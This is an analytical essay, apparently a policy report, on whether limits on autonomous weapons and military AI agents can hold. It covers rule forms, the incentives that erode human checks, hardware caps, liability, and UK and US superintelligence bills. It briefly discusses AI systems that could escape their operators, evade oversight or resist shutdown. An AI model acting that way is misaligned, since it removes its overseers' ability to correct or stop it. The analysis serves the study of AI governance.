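| Jamming | Breaks: forbids lock-on guidance, and cables replace only part of it | Holds: guidance and search software are narrow | Holds at a cost: allows lock-on, but not search drones where the link fails early | Holds at a cost: leaves lock-on alone, but few search drones could comply | Holds: civilians do not need jam-proof weapons |
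| Swarms | Breaks: every drone would need its own pilot | Holds: dividing up targets takes simple rules | Holds at a cost: needs more operators or group approval | Holds at a cost: swarms could pick out vehicles in areas without civilians, but not infantry | Holds: civilian swarms can wait for an operator |
| Short warning | Breaks: forbids the automatic mode of Phalanx | Holds: tracking a missile is a narrow task | Breaks: a salvo leaves no time to select each missile | Holds: close to how navies use Phalanx now | Holds: few civilians shoot down missiles |
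| Lost contact under water | Breaks: uncrewed submarines could not even steer themselves | Holds: recognising a propeller is a narrow task | Breaks: forbids self-triggering mines and uncrewed torpedo carriers | Holds at a cost: short permissions in small areas | Holds: survey vehicles carry no torpedoes |
| Machine-speed cyber attack | Breaks: AI could not isolate an infected machine by itself | Holds at a cost in defence; breaks in attack, which needs a planner | Holds: covers weapons, not intrusions | Holds: the same | Holds at a cost: utilities face the same attackers without the army's agents |
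| Demand for general models | Holds at a cost: models may advise but not act | Holds at a cost: the same | Holds: staff work is outside it | Holds: excludes advisory software | Breaks: military orders pay for the models that the limit forbids |

A limit can survive simply because it does not cover the system in question. Human selection and bounded autonomy survive the demand for cyber attack and for general models in this way. A country that adopted only these rules could still build an agent that breaks into foreign networks and plans a whole campaign. Narrow autonomy has the opposite gap, and it survives four of the six pressures because it lets armies build the weapons they want, including the V2U.

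The two gaps do not overlap, so one country could adopt bounded autonomy for weapons and narrow autonomy for everything else without having to control its drones by cable. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for roughly this combination. His essay covers general AI, and the institute's *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan* promotes a treaty that would prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and ensure meaningful human control over the others.

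A rule that humans must select targets fails for mines and for defence against missiles and drones, but legislators could make exceptions for both. The Pentagon's directive already exempts both from its senior review. Each exception makes the rule easier to accept but harder to police, because a turret that may fire at drones can also fire at people. Without the exceptions, weapons would have to operate more slowly. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* accepts this, arguing that autonomous weapons may have to run at human speed and that human input in earlier phases is no substitute for control during use. Requiring control during use would also rule out most pre-delegation, so an uncrewed submarine could hardly fire a torpedo.

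A military exemption looks the easiest of the five forms to adopt, because military leaders have no reason to oppose it, but it would weaken the civilian limit. The same few companies build general models for offices and for armed forces. If a civilian limit forbade autonomous general systems but the Pentagon could still order them, those companies would keep the staff, data and computers needed to make them, and the systems the limit was meant to protect the public from would already exist. This matters most to people who fear a loss of control over AI, because a military system that escaped its operators would be no safer than a civilian one.

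### Why the line might keep moving

Gwern Branwen's essay on tool AIs gives two reasons to expect any such limit to erode. An agent is faster than a tool that waits for a person, so in a competition the owners of agents win. Agents also learn better, because they can choose what to try next, which data to collect and which calculations are worth making, so over time they should become more capable than tools.

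Aguirre, who wants tool-only limits to hold, describes the same process in a headquarters. A commander faces an enemy with AI-assisted command and uses a similar system, whose advice is repeatedly good. Aguirre asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead", which could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

The search drone described earlier shows how the pressure grows as software improves. Its software flags a share *d* of the valid targets, which make up a share *p* of the vehicles, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. Suppose the operator has no time to check some of the proposed strikes. A commander gains by letting them go ahead as long as a wrong strike costs less than

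*dp* / (*f*(1 − *p*))

times what a correct strike is worth. With one valid target in 50 vehicles, 95 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms, the result is 0.97. A commander who thinks that one wrong strike cancels out one correct strike would, just barely, keep the check. If better software cuts false alarms to 0.2 per cent, the result is 9.7. The same commander would now drop the check, and so would one who considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Their values have not changed, only the software.

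Permitted systems also make forbidden ones easier to build. Each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target, the army gains a labelled example that it can use to train a system to replace the operator. The same Nvidia module can track a chosen target or choose one itself, and the same Ukrainian company makes interceptors and strike drones. A language model that only answers questions can become an agent with some extra software. In many of these cases the limit is a setting that a government under attack could change within hours.

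### What slows the erosion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes getting the benefits of general AI without a general agent. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, uses many services that each do one bounded task and then stop. Aguirre cites it as an example of the composite systems he favours, in which no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what passes between the parts. In a military headquarters, one program could read reports, another match coordinates and a third compare routes, with an officer deciding what goes from one to the next.

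Modular systems answer Gwern's claim about capability better than his claim about speed. A chain of good specialist programs may plan as well as one agent, but the officer between them slows the process. Someone in a hurry can connect the programs directly, and together they then form a general agent. Aguirre concedes that modular systems may take more engineering than one huge network, but he expects limits on computing power to offset this by making the huge network harder to build.

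Battlefield evidence is a stronger reply. Jamming, swarms, missile defence and submarines all push armies towards autonomy, but hardly at all towards generality. Gwern's argument therefore predicts the loss of human selection much better than the loss of limits that keep autonomy narrow. Cyber attack is the exception, because the work consists of trying something, seeing the result and changing the plan.

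Armies can also relieve much of the pressure for autonomy by other means. Fibre-optic cables keep drones under control despite jamming, seven operators can check the actions proposed by a hundred drones, and earlier detection gives an air defence crew more time to decide. Hardening a network keeps out many attackers, however fast they act. But these substitutes require money and people, and a cable limits a drone's range. A rich army at peace can adopt them more easily than Ukraine, which is short of pilots, so a limit that relies on them will probably weaken first in countries at war.

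The formula also favours bounded autonomy over human selection. Its result rises steeply with the share of valid targets, reaching about 48 where half the vehicles in an area are valid. The ICRC's conditions confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, where that share is high and commanders gain most from autonomy. A human-selection rule forbids autonomy there too, so commanders have a reason to break the rule even where few mistakes would follow. Bounded autonomy is harder to sustain far behind the front, where links fail first and civilian traffic is heavy, because a commander who puts little value on civilian lives would gain from breaking the limit there.

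Some limits are physical. A small drone's battery restricts how long and how far it can search, whatever its software allows, so some of the ICRC's limits on time and area are built into cheap weapons. A submarine that patrols for weeks has no such limit. It would need a device that permanently disables its torpedoes after a set time. Inspectors could at least examine that device before the submarine sailed.

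Aguirre relies on hardware controls to limit general AI. Software can be copied and changed instantly, but specialised chips are expensive, few companies make them, and manufacturers can build in features that report or restrict their use. His caps are too high to stop military agents, though. He estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running a model perform 10^18 operations a second, so his cap of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to some 100,000 chips. The median run in the attacks on AISI's hardened network cost $168, which is far below that scale. His training cap was also higher than any model had needed when he wrote in March 2025, so it would have allowed every model that existed then.

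For systems below the caps, Aguirre would first make companies pay for harm, because governments could do that sooner than set up a licensing system. He does not think liability alone can prevent large-scale risks, and it is weakest in war. Relatives of people killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 an appeals court held that neither the government nor the companies could be held liable, because the harm arose from combat. If courts treated AI the same way, a developer would face strict liability for an agent that damaged a hospital's computers in civilian use, but possibly none if the agent did so on a military operation. Legislators who want a narrow-autonomy limit to bind armed forces would therefore also need Aguirre's proposed licensing, which requires approval before a model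 is trained and so before anyone decides where to use it.

### What current proposals would require of armed forces

American bills to limit the Pentagon's use of AI allow for its rapid adoption. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her bill, opens by stating that the department must embrace AI "at speed and at scale". The bill would ban AI control of nuclear launches and prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), the defence secretary could waive the rule on lethal force in writing but could not delegate that power. The waiver lets the limit survive a sudden threat, but makes it depend on the person with the strongest reason to set it aside. The Congress.wiki summary also notes that classified annexes could keep important details from the public.

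Proposals to ban superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, restrict what a system can do rather than what it may shoot at. The proposal that most explicitly covers government is the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the British campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament in September 2026. The draft defines superintelligence by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Its prohibitions have no defence exemption. The clause "This Part binds the Crown" ends both the part that contains the ban and the part that controls earlier stages of development.

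The controls on earlier stages matter more to the armed forces than the ban. The draft lists "precursor skills" that signal progress towards superintelligence, including the ability to gain unauthorised access to networks independently. An ability counts as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory" or falls short of meaningful direction. Deliberately working to improve such a skill would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and good intentions would be no defence, so a British officer who had an agent trained to break into enemy networks by itself would risk prison. The draft would not stop that officer from launching a drone that chooses its own targets, because its weapons clause covers AI that can independently design, produce, modify or procure weapons but does not mention AI that fires them.

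The draft has two gaps that a defence ministry could use. The first is that the part on enforcement, which provides for inspections and orders to stop work, has no clause binding the Crown. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication, so inspectors might have no right to enter a military laboratory. The second is that the offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, so British forces could probably buy a hacking agent that an American company had trained in America, provided it fell short of superintelligence.

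The draft is unlikely to test any of this soon. The government will not support it, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI also supports an amendment that would give ministers a shutdown power. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the systems covered as able to "autonomously compromise national security". Taken alone, that phrase could fit a hacking agent that nobody would call superintelligent, but the definition also requires that the system can escape human oversight and upend international stability.

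The American counterpart, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, is vaguer about the military. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, but it does not mention the armed forces. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so much would depend on how the bill defines "entity". A new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", and the Pentagon could argue that its own attacks are authorised.

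According to its summary, the American bill covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so, which closes part of the loophole that a harmless setting creates. Many of the general models that the Pentagon wants for staff work might qualify. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had written its rules, which would delay the Pentagon's suppliers even if the department itself were exempt. Pinsent Masons expects the bill to make no progress under the present administration and Congress.

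Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that cap. By the paper's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum. Existing models would remain in use, so a headquarters could keep its current AI adviser but could not commission a much larger one, at least with today's training methods.

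This design avoids the problem of settings because it does not depend on what an army does with a model, but it conflicts with military secrecy. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Exempting military data centres would leave the most likely place for cheating unmonitored, but including them would bring inspectors close to classified work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. They also list disrupting superintelligence projects "if needed" among the means of enforcement, so armed forces could end up enforcing the limit rather than being subject to it.

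Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that soldiers should want such a ban. He writes that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", which cannot improve or copy itself or resist being shut down. A superintelligent system could do all three, so he concludes that no state would gain from building one. If he is right, each state's best choice is not to build one, whatever its rivals do. Aguirre is similarly encouraged that armed forces chose not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, "rather than being prevented by others".

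Browne's argument is persuasive for a system that everyone agrees nobody can control, but much less so for earlier agents that obey well enough to be useful. The British draft treats independent hacking as a warning sign of superintelligence, while the US Army, through its ECHOTRIBBLE programme, is seeking agents that hack with minimal human oversight.
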